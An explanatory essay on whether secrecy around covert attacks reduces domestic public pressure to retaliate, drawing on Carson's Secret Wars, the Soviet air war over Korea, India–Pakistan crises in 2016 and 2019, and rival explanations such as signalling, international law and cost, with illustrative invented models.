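# Domestic public pressure as the link between secrecy and restraint

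## Covert action, its audiences and the claim in brief

A state that suffers a secret attack often does not respond with force. One explanation is that its leaders face less public pressure to retaliate when citizens don't know about the attack. Suppose an explosion wrecks part of a state's research laboratory. Within a week, the intelligence services tell the state's leaders that a rival government planted the device, while the public hears only of an electrical fault. No journalist asks when the government will strike back, and no opposition politician calls the president weak. The leaders can weigh a response, or decide against one, without the public expecting them to act. If the rival government had boasted of the explosion on television, the same leaders might have found it much harder to do nothing.

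Secrecy also benefits the rival government. Its own citizens do not know that it bombed a foreign laboratory, so nobody at home asks whether the attack was legal, wise or worth the risk.

### What counts as covert

An overt action is a hostile act that its author openly claims. A covert action is one whose sponsor intends to hide its role. This distinction follows the U.S. Code section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, which defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes intelligence gathering, law enforcement and "traditional" diplomatic or military activities. Because it depends on what the government intended, an operation that leaks the next day is still legally a covert action.

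"Covert" differs from "clandestine", though "clandestine" is often used in its place. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains that clandestine work conceals the activity itself, whereas covert work conceals the sponsor. A spy who copies a laboratory's files without leaving a trace has worked clandestinely. If the laboratory is bombed instead, the damage is visible, and the sponsor can hide only its own role.

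An older American standard was stricter. A National Security Council directive of June 1948, reproduced in the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, required the CIA to plan operations so that outsiders would see no sign of US responsibility and the government, if caught, could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The phrase "plausible deniability" comes from this directive.

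Scholars disagree about how secret an action must be to count as covert. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, contrast two definitions. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo call an act covert if its sponsor does not acknowledge it and most observers do not know of it or cannot tell who sponsored it. Lindsey O'Rourke requires only that the intervening state not publicly acknowledge its role. Russia's use of soldiers in uniforms without insignia in eastern Ukraine in 2014 was covert by O'Rourke's definition but not by Carson and Yarhi-Milo's, because outside observers quickly identified the soldiers as Russian.

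*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) traces the confusion to a habit of treating visibility and acknowledgement as the same thing. A state's role can be apparent to everybody and still go unacknowledged. British officials in the mid-1960s distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody could prove Britain's role, and ideally nobody would suspect it. In a deniable one, there might be respectable evidence of British involvement, but ministers judged that they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

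A "denied but obvious action" is one that a government denies although public evidence points to its involvement. Bloch and McManus call such acts "nominally covert". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, writing about US operations in Venezuela, calls an "acknowledged" covert activity an oxymoron, because a government that confirms its role has given up the defining feature of covert action.

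The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence, because a broad definition covers two different cases. If a state holds back after an attack that nobody could trace, secrecy may be part of the reason. If newspapers have already traced the attack, secrecy cannot be the reason, and any effect must come from the denial.

Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack and with what certainty, is also distinct from denial. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) treats certainty as a scale of confidence and deniability as a political condition that the attacker arranges, for instance by using a proxy force or a cyberattack. The two often go together, but a victim can be sure who attacked it even when the attacker denies responsibility outright. Sukin and Hedgecock count silence as an implicit denial, but Bloch and McManus suspect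 that it works less well than an outright one because people may read it as an admission.

### Who knows what

An action is secret from particular audiences. Four matter for the domestic argument: the leaders and the public of the attacking state, and the leaders and the public of the target state. Other governments also watch, but they are not domestic audiences in either country.

| Audience | Covert action | Denied but obvious action | Overt action |
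|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's leaders | Know | Know | Know |
| Target's leaders | Often know or strongly suspect | Know, or are close to certain | Know |
| Target's public | Sees nothing, or sees damage with no known author | Sees evidence and a denial | Knows |
| Attacker's public | Usually knows nothing | Hears the accusation and its own government's denial | Knows |

The target's leaders often know about covert action against them. Cormac and Aldrich recount that when Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent the people in charge of it a Christmas card. Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, compares covert action to theatre in an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019). In his comparison, the adversary is a fellow performer who can see backstage, where the covert activity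 happens, while domestic audiences usually see only the front of the stage.

The attacker's public also sometimes knows about covert action. Several mainstream American newspapers discussed the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. "The public" is also a loose term, because there are elites between ordinary citizens and the cabinet, such as politicians, officials, military officers and commentators with a voice in foreign policy. Some receive secret briefings and some can start a public outcry, so an attack hidden from voters can still cause trouble in the legislature.

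### The claim as a chain

For the target state, the argument runs in four steps.

1. The attack stays hidden from the target's public, or the public hears of it but doubts who did it.
2. The public therefore demands less retaliation than it would after an open attack.
3. The leaders would have paid a political price at home for failing to answer an open attack.
4. Relieved of that price, they hold back.

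Any of these steps can fail. An attack may leak, or the target's own government may publicise it to win sympathy abroad. Citizens who hear a denial may disbelieve it and want revenge anyway. A leader with a safe majority, or with no elections to face, may have little to fear from doing nothing. The last step is the hardest to check, because leaders who hold back may be afraid of a wider war or short of weapons, in which case they would also have held back after an open attack. Restraint after a secret attack is therefore weak evidence for the claim on its own. The claim needs evidence that the leaders feared their public and acted differently because the public did not know.

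The first step can also happen in two ways. People who have never heard of an attack make no demands about it, but this requires the secret to be well kept. People who have heard of the attack but are unsure who did it may hesitate for fear of punishing the wrong country, or may feel less publicly challenged when the attacker denies responsibility. This can happen even when the secret is poorly kept, provided some citizens give weight to the denial.

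A government can hold back by responding less often or less severely, and it may do one without the other. Escalation here means a response that crosses a threshold the other side considers significant, such as the step from computer attack to bombing. In survey experiments with US military cadets, Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks made escalation more likely but less intense. Deniability could therefore limit the severity of a conflict without preventing escalation.

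The attacker's side has a chain of its own.

1. The attacker's public and most of its legislators do not learn of the operation, or cannot establish their government's part in it.
2. The leaders therefore face little scrutiny or debate.
3. An open attack would have cost them something at home, in votes, in legislative support or in awkward questions about legality.
4. Spared that cost, they are freer to attack, and freer to stop if the operation goes badly.

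The steps linking secrecy to restraint can fail here too. American presidents must report covert actions to the intelligence committees of Congress, so secrecy from voters does not mean secrecy from every legislator. Exposure does not always reduce a president's public support either. Cormac and Aldrich report that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs landing failed publicly, which astounded him.

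Secrecy makes the target less likely to retaliate, but it also removes a restraint on the original attack, so more secrecy could lead to milder responses and more attacks. Carson makes a similar point about wars in which both governments keep quiet about covert involvement, where an intervener who does not expect exposure runs less risk and may be more willing to intervene.

### The price of doing nothing and the price of a broken threat

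The third step for the target depends on the cost of inaction, the domestic penalty a leader faces for not answering an attack. Political scientists have written far more about a related idea, the audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which either leader can attack, escalate or back down at any point. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) gives the usual short definition of an audience cost as the domestic penalty for making foreign threats and then backing down.

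An audience cost thus requires a threat. In the hypothetical case, the president said nothing about the laboratory before the explosion, so there is no promise to break. Voters may still punish the president if the public finds out who did it and the president does nothing. Had the president warned the week before that any attack on the laboratory would bring war, doing nothing would also break that threat, and the two penalties would be hard to tell apart. A leader can avoid audience costs by not making threats, but this doesn't protect the leader from being punished for inaction once the attack is public knowledge.

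In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) distinguish the public's concern for national honour from its disapproval of empty threats. They cite Thomas Schelling's remark that "with chicken it takes two not to play", meaning that a state that declines a public challenge has already lost face, whatever its leader said beforehand. They searched the histories of crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that publics punished leaders for the empty threat itself, but plenty that publics cared about national honour. This weakens the theory of audience costs and mildly supports the claim about secrecy, which needs only the concern for honour. The support is mild because people can care about honour without removing a leader over it, and Snyder and Borghard did not set out to measure whether publics removed leaders after covert attacks.

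### How researchers test the links

It is hard to tell from past crises whether denial calms a public, since governments presumably deny most often when they expect denial to work. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read versions of a short scenario that differ in one detail. Bloch and McManus had Americans read a fictional report in which a foreign navy sinks two US oil tankers and the foreign government either claims responsibility or denies it. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so researchers can attribute a gap in their support for air strikes to the denial. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey puts the crucial fact in front of respondents more plainly than real news coverage might. Surveys can test doubt and denial, but anyone who answers a question about an attack has just heard of it, so researchers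 have to study wholly hidden attacks through archives and testimony.

Mediation analysis tries to explain why the groups differ by estimating how much of an effect runs through an intermediate belief or feeling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a denial lowers readers' certainty about the culprit by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and that among people who read the same version, each extra point of certainty goes with 0.3 points more support for air strikes. The effect that runs through certainty is then 20 × 0.3, or 6 points. If the denial cut support by 15 points in all, certainty accounts for 40 per cent of the drop, and the other 9 points come by some other path. This estimate rests on a strong assumption, because the researcher randomised the denial but not the certainty. Doves, people who oppose a forceful response, may be quicker to doubt the evidence and would oppose air strikes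 anyway. In that case the figure of 0.3 partly reflects their general outlook, and the estimate overstates the role of certainty.

### The questions that decide the matter

How far domestic pressure explains restraint after secret attacks depends on the answers to these questions:

- Do records of past crises show leaders worrying about their publics when they kept an attack quiet, or do other motives for secrecy explain their conduct as well or better?
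- Do citizens demand less retaliation when the attacker denies the act or the evidence is uncertain?
- Do they react less to a computer attack than to one that kills people?
- Does the pressure to retaliate start with ordinary citizens, or with hawks, people who favour a forceful response, among the elites?
- How much debate does an attacking government really escape by acting in secret?
- Do autocrats, who face no free elections, feel any of this pressure?
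- Does the pressure grow when the target is a prestige project, a technology programme that a government and its citizens treat as a mark of national standing, and what would follow at home if that project were the country's leading effort in artificial intelligence?

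## The case that secrecy spares leaders from public pressure

Austin Carson makes the fullest case that leaders keep attacks secret to avoid public pressure for a wider war in *Secret Wars* (2018), which covers powerful states that secretly join other countries' wars. Rival governments nearly always find out, yet they often keep the secret too. Carson argues that both governments want to keep the war small and that an informed public makes this harder.

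Carson argues that once a war is under way, the more pressing danger at home comes from hawks who want to hit back harder. A leader who prefers a limited war then has a reason to hide the enemy's provocations from the public. Many political scientists had offered the opposite explanation, in which a leader more warlike than the voters uses secrecy to fight a war they would reject. Carson accepts that this also happens.

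### Why limited war became harder

Carson traces the practice to the First World War. In the interview with E-International Relations, he said that leaders had seen how easily a regional war could spread, and how miscalculation and hawkish pressure at home helped it spread. Keeping a war limited may require a government to leave some enemy bases alone, let some attacks pass and perhaps settle for a draw, and mass politics makes those choices harder to defend. An eighteenth-century king could give up a province and explain the decision to a few ministers, but the governments of 1914–18 had conscripted millions of men, faced a popular press and had to justify any compromise to families who had lost sons. Shulsky (2019), in a review also titled *Secret Wars*, summarises the argument as being that leaders on both sides keep room for manoeuvre if they can avoid public demands to win by whatever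 means necessary.

Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, reports Carson's point that aircraft and submarines made it easier for states to use force anonymously.

Secrecy weakens hawks in both countries. If one power secretly sends pilots to fight another, hawks in the country under attack have no incident to point to. In the country that sent the pilots, nobody demands revenge for the ones who die, and the government can bring the rest home without a visible defeat. If the attacked government detects the pilots, it could expose them and win sympathy abroad, but its own citizens would then expect a response, and the accused government would find it harder to back down in public. If the attacked government says nothing, both governments can still stop. Carson calls this silence "collusion", although the two governments rarely agree on it explicitly. Silence can also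 reassure the rival government directly, an explanation that does not depend on public opinion.

The argument depends on what counts as a wider war. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), the reviewer John Schuessler quotes Carson's definition of large-scale escalation as either a war that has spread across a region or further, or direct, large-scale and "publicly acknowledged" combat among major powers. Under the second half of this definition, two major powers can fight each other on a large scale without this counting as escalation, as long as neither admits it. Part of the link between secrecy and limited war is therefore true by definition, but evidence can test the claim that secrecy stopped the fighting from spreading.

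### The secret air war over Korea

*Secret Wars* opens with the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, but by October American-led United Nations forces had driven them back and were nearing the Chinese border. Mao Zedong agreed to send Chinese troops and asked for Soviet help in the air. Stalin had once promised to handle the air war, but he had changed his mind by 10 October, according to Steven Zaloga's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991). He feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack, so he offered more MiG-15 jet fighters and limited air support instead. The historian Kathryn Weathersby says in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III* that he could not refuse altogether because Chinese troops had to cross the bridges over the Yalu river and China had no air force to protect them.

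Soviet pilots began fighting in November 1950 from bases in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. They flew aircraft with false markings and wore foreign uniforms (North Korean according to Zaloga, Chinese according to Weathersby). They had orders to speak Korean over the radio, but few if any understood it, so they carried a small tablet with common messages spelled out in Cyrillic. They also had to stay over communist-held territory and away from the Yellow Sea, so that UN forces would be less likely to capture them. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected over UN-held territory and shot himself to avoid capture.

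The disguise failed in air combat. Pilots spoke Russian over the radio, commanders relaxed the rules, and in the later years of the war Soviet fighters often flew with Soviet insignia.

American intelligence had good evidence of a Soviet role within five months. At the end of March 1951 the CIA (1951) reported that Air Force eavesdroppers had heard urgent radio traffic "in excellent Russian" between fighters and Soviet ground controllers. Analysts had suspected Soviet involvement for some time, and the agency called this the first acceptable evidence. In July 1952 the CIA (1952) reported, based on intercepts from that spring, that Soviet pilots had flown about three-quarters of the enemy fighters in combat over North Korea and Chinese pilots about a tenth.

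The Soviet role was large. Schuessler, in Goddard's roundtable, cites Carson's figure of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel over the whole war, many of whom worked on the ground with radar and anti-aircraft guns. The US Air Force acknowledged losing 139 aircraft in air-to-air combat, presumably many of them to Soviet pilots. American leaders thus knew that the Soviet Union was killing American airmen, news that might have set off a demand for war.

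Soviet pilots' part in the Korean War was not publicised. Zaloga wrote in 1991 that reports of them had gone unconfirmed for some forty years, until Soviet veterans began to talk. The American pilot Royce Williams received the Medal of Honor in February 2026, aged 100, for a dogfight with Soviet jets. According to SOAA's *Secret Dogfight Takes Center Stage as Korean War Veteran Received Medal* (2026), his part in the dogfight had stayed secret for half a century.

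The secret was never complete, however. Less than two months after the armistice, a New Zealand newspaper article, The Press' *SOVIET PILOTS IN KOREA* (1953), quoted Lieutenant-General S. E. Anderson, commander of the US Fifth Air Force. He said that whole formations of Russian-flown MiGs had fought American Sabres. The article added that there had already been many reports of Russian pilots in Korea, so attentive readers could have suspected the truth during the war, although they lacked official confirmation. The timing of Anderson's statement fits Carson's argument, since a general could speak more freely once there was no longer a war to widen. It doesn't prove the argument, because the armistice also removed military reasons for silence.

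### What the records show about fear of the public

American records clearly show that officials detected the Soviet role in the air war and feared a world war. In July 1952 a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union over North Korea. The agencies judged that Moscow almost certainly believed it could commit more air power in North Korea and Manchuria, "under methods presently employed", without serious risk of a wider war. They doubted that Moscow believed it could send Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. Their conclusions do not mention American public opinion. The omission counts only slightly against Carson, since the agencies' task was to predict what the communist governments would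 do.

In the American RadioWorks interview, Weathersby says that Truman kept the secret so that there would be no "domestic outcry" for war against the Soviet Union. She is a specialist on the Soviet side of the war, but she cites no document for Truman's motive in the interview. Carson reaches a similar conclusion from declassified records. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an earlier article on the Korean case, he argues that concealment let both powers exceed the war's limits without arousing "hard-to-resist pressure to escalate further".

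The Spanish Civil War of the 1930s, in which Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all intervened covertly, provides clearer evidence of the mechanism. Winter-Levy describes records Carson found of Nazi Germany monitoring the Soviet role and adjusting its own to avoid emboldening hawkish opinion in France and Britain. Germany therefore limited its covert action because it feared the effect on foreign publics, which is consistent with Carson's argument. But this evidence concerns the intervener, so it doesn't show whether French or British leaders would have fought if their citizens had known more.

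Schuessler reports that Carson's theory correctly accounts for both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of 16 interventions. This is a good record for the theory as a whole, but it covers both domestic pressure and communication between rival leaders, so the score doesn't show how many of the 12 cases depended on the public. In his reply to the reviewers, Carson says that domestic dynamics are "only half the story" and that the other half can work regardless of the public mood.

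A government might also keep quiet about an enemy's attack because, as Shulsky points out, the news could frighten its own public and increase opposition to the war. If Americans had learned during the Korean War that they were already fighting the Soviet Union, they might have demanded either bombing raids on Manchuria or the return of their troops. Truman had a domestic reason to keep quiet in either case, but only the demand for bombing fits the claim that secrecy prevents retaliation.

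Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, doubts that secrecy is as safe for an elected leader as Carson suggests. If the public wants firmness, a leader who responds only in secret looks passive. If the secret leaks, voters may feel that the leader has evaded democratic checks, even if they would have supported the policy. Weeks notes that the book covers few covert interventions by democracies, and that most of them accompanied an open military effort that let the leader look tough. The one large exception is American aid to Afghan rebels from 1980. The American public was then weary of war and unlikely to push its leaders into one, so the case offers little evidence about hawkish pressure.

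Carson concedes in reply that covert action can create a mistaken impression of inaction, but suggests that leaders can correct it. President Johnson fought openly in Vietnam while keeping riskier operations in Laos secret. A president can also brief an intelligence committee behind closed doors, partly to show hawkish legislators that the government is doing more than it appears. These remedies would calm hawkish elites, but a secret briefing cannot reassure voters.

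Gaps in the records make these questions harder to settle. Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, observes that states that want secrecy during an operation often want it afterwards, so they destroy or withhold the files. The gaps are probably larger for authoritarian governments and for recent or small operations. Even for the Vietnam War, historians lack reliable figures for Soviet troops and deaths. Reiter also asks why a public denial should matter when everyone knows the truth, a question Carson largely leaves to future research.

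Leaders can also use publicity to create pressure. In a University of Chicago podcast (2020), Carson says that Washington cared a great deal about where Soviet pilots flew and could tolerate flights that only kept North Korea from losing. If the pilots had attacked American troops behind their own lines, he suggests, the government might have revealed their involvement to build support for action. If so, the public didn't know about the pilots partly because Truman had decided to hold back, though its ignorance may also have contributed to that decision.

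### A model of the decision to retaliate

A simple model shows when secrecy can change a leader's decision. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a leader retaliates if

g + qK > c

Here g is the leader's own gain from retaliating, such as deterring the next attack, and K is the domestic penalty for inaction. The variable q is the share of the public, from 0 to 1, that knows of the attack and blames the attacker, and c is the expected harm from escalation.

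A leader with g = 2, K = 6 and c = 5 holds back if the attack is nearly secret (q = 0.1), because the left-hand side is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, which is less than 5. If the attack is widely known (q = 0.8), the public's greater knowledge raises the left-hand side to 2 + 4.8 = 6.8, and the same leader retaliates.

| Invented case | g | K | c | Nearly secret (q = 0.1) | Widely known (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
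| Secrecy decides | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.6: holds back | 6.8: retaliates |
| Public punishes inaction only mildly | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.2: holds back | 3.6: holds back |
| Leader wants to retaliate anyway | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6.6: retaliates | 10.8: retaliates |
| Escalation is too costly | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2.6: holds back | 6.8: holds back |

Secrecy doesn't change the leader's decision in the other three cases. With K = 2, even complete public knowledge brings the total only to 4, so the leader holds back. With g = 6, the leader would retaliate even if no citizen heard of the attack.

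To state the general condition, let s be the value of q when the attack is secret and p its higher value when the attack is public. Secrecy turns retaliation into restraint only if

g + sK ≤ c < g + pK

If K is above zero, this condition is equivalent to s ≤ (c − g)/K < p. In the case where secrecy decides, the threshold (c − g)/K is (5 − 2)/6 = 0.5. A denial would change the decision if it lowered q from 0.55 to 0.45, but not if it lowered q from 0.8 to 0.6. If secrecy could be perfect and publicity complete, the condition would simplify to g ≤ c < g + K. The leader must then have no wish to retaliate for its own sake, and the penalty for inaction must be large enough to outweigh that reluctance.

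This helps answer Schuessler's objection, which asks why domestic hawks would have so much influence if a wider war would be as disastrous as Carson assumes. In the model, a very large c does make secrecy unnecessary, as the last row of the table shows, and voters who understood the danger might also punish restraint less, which would lower K. Carson answers that leaders fear unintended escalation through a series of smaller steps. A single reprisal with a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that would bring a loss of 500 has an expected loss of only 0.01 × 500 = 5. Hawks could plausibly push a leader into such a reprisal, even though almost nobody wants the war it might start.

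The model can also include Weeks's worry about leaks. Suppose the leader in the first row keeps the attack secret but sees a 30 per cent chance that it will leak, with a penalty of 10 for having ignored the attack and hidden it. This adds 3 to the expected loss from doing nothing, raising the total from 2.6 to 5.6, which is above 5. A leader who expects leaks may therefore retaliate against an attack that the public has not yet heard of. Winter-Levy points out that satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators have made covert programmes easier to expose, so this risk has probably grown since the Korean War.

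### India and Pakistan in 2016 and 2019

Two crises between India and Pakistan, in 2016 and 2019, seem to fit the model well. Both began when militants killed Indian security personnel in Indian-administered Kashmir, and in both India announced that it had struck back across the Line of Control, the military line that divides the disputed region. Pakistan denied the 2016 strike and did not openly retaliate, but it acknowledged the 2019 strike and retaliated within about a day.

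The 2016 crisis followed an assault on an army base near Uri that killed 19 Indian soldiers. On 29 September India's director general of military operations announced that troops had crossed the Line of Control overnight and attacked militants' staging posts. Pakistan's army denied that any raid had taken place. It said Indian troops had fired across the line and killed two Pakistani soldiers, a familiar kind of incident. It later took journalists to the area to support its account.

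This differs from the covert actions in Carson's book, because the attacker claimed the raid and the target denied it. The effect on Pakistani politics could still have been similar. If citizens believed their army, they had no raid to avenge, and q stayed low even though India had announced the attack. Indian leaders could tell their voters that they had answered Uri, so both governments had an account of events that allowed them to stop.

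In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot. Pakistan's military spokesman announced the incursion on Twitter before the Indian government had commented publicly. Pakistan said the bombs had hit empty woodland, while India said they had killed many militants. The next day Pakistani aircraft struck in Indian-administered Kashmir, where Pakistan said they had aimed at open ground. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot.

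The two crises differed in more than public knowledge, which makes them weaker evidence for the domestic argument. In 2016 Indian soldiers made a short ground raid inside disputed Kashmir, where both armies had crossed the line before. In 2019 India bombed Balakot, which lies beyond Kashmir in territory that India does not claim. India had not bombed Pakistan from the air since their war of 1971. Pakistani leaders therefore had more reason to answer the Balakot strike to deter further attacks, whatever their citizens thought, which means a higher g in the model. If g rose from 2 to 6 while c stayed at 5, Pakistan would have retaliated in 2019 even if it could have kept the bombing secret.

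Denial was also less practical in 2019 because people near Balakot heard the explosions and reporters could visit the craters, whereas a night raid on remote posts leaves little for outsiders to see. Pakistan also had a different prime minister and army chief in each crisis. The leaders in 2019 may have judged the risks differently, or been more confident that an air strike on open ground would not start a war.

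Pakistan's leaders may also have decided to retaliate before they decided to publicise the Balakot strike. The military announced the strike within hours, when it could at least have waited. Commanders who already meant to respond had no reason to hide the attack, and announcing it would help them justify the response. If commanders wanted to avoid a fight in 2016, they had a strong reason to deny that year's raid. Publicity and retaliation would then go together even if leaders did not fear their voters. To separate these explanations, a historian would need records of what Pakistani leaders discussed before they chose what to tell the public.

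Carson told E-International Relations that his theory covers sustained covert campaigns in limited wars that risk wider escalation. He thinks secrecy often has other motives in isolated raids that don't involve other major powers, so the India–Pakistan comparison bears more on the broader claim about public pressure than on *Secret Wars* itself.

Events after Pakistan's reprisal also limit that broader claim. Both publics now knew about the strikes, Indians had seen their captured pilot on video, and India's government faced a general election within weeks. Yet Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and India launched no further air strikes.

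## Rival explanations for why states act in secret

Carson accepts that states have reasons for secrecy other than fear of a hawkish public. In a passage that Shulsky quotes from *Secret Wars*, he writes that his theory "does not claim to be a 'master cause' of all secrecy in war", and that other motives can operate in the same conflict. In his reply to the reviewers in Goddard's roundtable, he compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife. A government may hide civilian deaths from a drone strike one day to avoid criticism from doves, and hide a regional power's sponsorship of a militia the next so that hawks do not call for retaliation.

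Political scientists have proposed at least five other reasons for acting in secret, and most of them would apply even if the target's citizens had no influence on their government.

### Reasons for secrecy and effects of secrecy

A state may hide an attack for one reason and benefit from the secrecy in another way. Suppose a navy conceals its part in sinking a ship because it wants to use the same kind of mine again. Even if the admirals never consider the other country's voters, those voters don't learn who sank the ship, so their government faces less pressure to respond. A document recording the admirals' motive would therefore not refute the claim that the target held back because it faced little public pressure, nor would a calm public prove that the admirals had planned for one.

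A full explanation has to cover why the attacker hides, why the target government keeps quiet about what it has found, and why it does not retaliate. Most of the rival explanations deal mainly with the attacker. According to Schuessler's review in the roundtable, Carson argues that the two older explanations of secrecy, military advantage and the evasion of dovish voters at home, do not easily explain why enemies collude.

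Targets may also respond mildly to covert attacks partly because those attacks are smaller and do less damage. Reiter points out in the same roundtable that an intervention has to stay fairly small to stay covert, because large numbers of troops are hard to hide. A simple comparison of how often states retaliate after covert and overt attacks would therefore attribute some of the effect of size to secrecy.

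### Signals to rival leaders

The half of Carson's theory that does not depend on public opinion concerns what rival leaders infer from each other's secrecy. Shulsky explains the logic. A state that intervenes covertly limits the size of its force and its choice of weapons, complicates its supply lines and gives up the credit it might earn by openly standing by an ally. Rival leaders who detect the operation can see the handicaps and infer that the intervener wants to keep the war small, since a state determined to win whatever the consequences would not accept these handicaps. If they then say nothing, they give up a chance to embarrass the intervener, so the intervener can infer that they want a limited war too.

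Carson gives the example of exchanges between Iran and the United States in the year before his June 2020 reply. He says a covert reaction to a provocation could look like a wish to calm matters, while an overt one could look like an invitation to a wider conflict.

In an earlier article, *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue instead that covert action can signal resolve, meaning a determination to stand firm. They studied declassified records on Soviet and American aid to the warring sides in Angola and Afghanistan, and found that adversaries and local allies noticed the aid and drew conclusions about the sender's resolve. The aid was a believable signal because the sender could not recover what it had spent, risked escalation by the other side and ran political risks at home.

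American policy in Afghanistan in the 1980s could have conveyed both resolve and restraint. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) recounts that American officials at first hid their modest aid to the Afghan rebels because they feared that exposure might bring a Soviet attack on Pakistan, through which the aid passed. In March 1985 President Reagan authorised more sophisticated weapons and set out to force a Soviet withdrawal, but his administration still concealed some of its activities to keep the war from escalating. Soviet leaders could have seen the better weapons as a sign of resolve and the continued concealment as a sign of restraint.

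The main weakness of the signalling explanation is that leaders can read the same act in opposite ways. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, observes that covert action usually costs less than overt action and carries smaller risks of escalation and trouble at home. A rival could reasonably conclude that a state acting covertly is not very committed. She also asks how a target can know that an operation is a signal when states have many other reasons to hide what they do. In her view, the case studies sometimes feel circular because the main message of a covert intervention seems to be that the state was willing to intervene covertly.

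The explanation that states act in secret to signal resolve depends partly on the public, because a leader runs a political risk at home only if somebody there would object to the operation. The explanation that they do so to signal limited aims is more clearly a rival to the domestic one, because such signals would work even between two governments that answered to nobody.

### International law and hypocrisy

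Michael Poznansky's *In the shadow of international law* (2020) uses the principle of nonintervention, the rule that states should not violate one another's sovereignty, to explain why states try to overthrow foreign governments covertly. The principle entered the United Nations Charter in 1945 and later the charter of the Organization of American States (OAS). Poznansky argues that a government first looks for a legal exemption that would let it act openly. If it finds none, it acts covertly, because an open breach would damage its credibility and expose it to charges of hypocrisy.

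He tests this on four American interventions in Latin America and the Caribbean. In the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, the United States could cite the safety of American citizens and the support of regional organisations, and it invaded openly. It had no such justification in Cuba in 1961 or Chile in 1970–73, and it acted covertly. He chose the region partly because the United States ran less risk of escalation there than elsewhere, which makes Carson's explanation less relevant. Erica De Bruin, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute, reports that he found little evidence in these cases that leaders worried about retaliation by rival powers.

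The Cuban records support the legal explanation well. De Bruin quotes President Eisenhower's complaint that "except for the existence of the OAS and its abhorrence of intervention", he would already have been thinking of building up American forces at Guantánamo. Thomas Mann, an assistant secretary of state, warned that an open intervention could at worst have a "catastrophic" effect on American leadership in the hemisphere. President Kennedy later scaled down the landing to make it harder to link to the United States. The press had already reported the plans, but Richard Bissell, the operation's chief architect, later said that it remained "technically deniable". This deniability could only have spared the United States from openly admitting a breach of its own commitments, since it could not have kept Fidel Castro or attentive newspaper readers from knowing about the operation.

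Shulsky mentions a similar motive that does not depend on law. A government whose propaganda presents it as peaceful and opposed to intervention may hide an intervention to protect that image.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the legal explanation badly. Responsible Statecraft's *Our covert regime change wars* (2021) notes that the United States had neither Security Council authorisation nor a legal justification, so the theory predicts a covert attempt. The United States invaded openly, and Poznansky acknowledges that the case may show the limits of his argument. The review also suggests that international law has restrained the United States less since the end of the Cold War. It adds that the Obama administration publicised its support for Syrian rebels to placate interventionists at home. If so, hawkish pressure led the administration to advertise an operation it had legal reasons to hide.

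De Bruin also questions the choice of cases. Both open interventions were large, with 21,000 American troops in the Dominican Republic and 8,000 in Grenada. American leaders may have acted openly there because they thought more was at stake, and the legal justification may have mattered less. She adds that the book does not address the pressure to escalate that leaders may face from their own constituents once an operation is public. The legal explanation accounts for an attacker's secrecy but gives the target no obvious reason to hold back, since a victim with the law on its side has a better excuse to respond.

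### Lower costs

O'Rourke's book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) explains secrecy as a way to limit the burdens of intervention. She counts 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. In her review of Carson and Yarhi-Milo, she writes that in most Cold War interventions American leaders thought the stakes too low to justify sending troops, and were not trying to avoid a world war. In Guatemala in 1954, for instance, policymakers understood that an invasion was more likely to succeed but chose a covert operation to commit fewer forces and resources and reduce the damage to their reputation.

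According to Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the target government, compared with 66 per cent of the overt ones. A simple calculation shows why a government might still prefer the covert option. Suppose, with invented values, that success is worth 100, an invasion costs 60 and a covert operation costs 10. The expected gain is then

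- 0.66 × 100 − 60 = 6 for the invasion
- 0.39 × 100 − 10 = 29 for the covert operation

The covert operation is the better choice even though it usually fails. The two success rates are not strictly comparable because there were only six overt attempts and leaders may have chosen harder targets for one method than the other.

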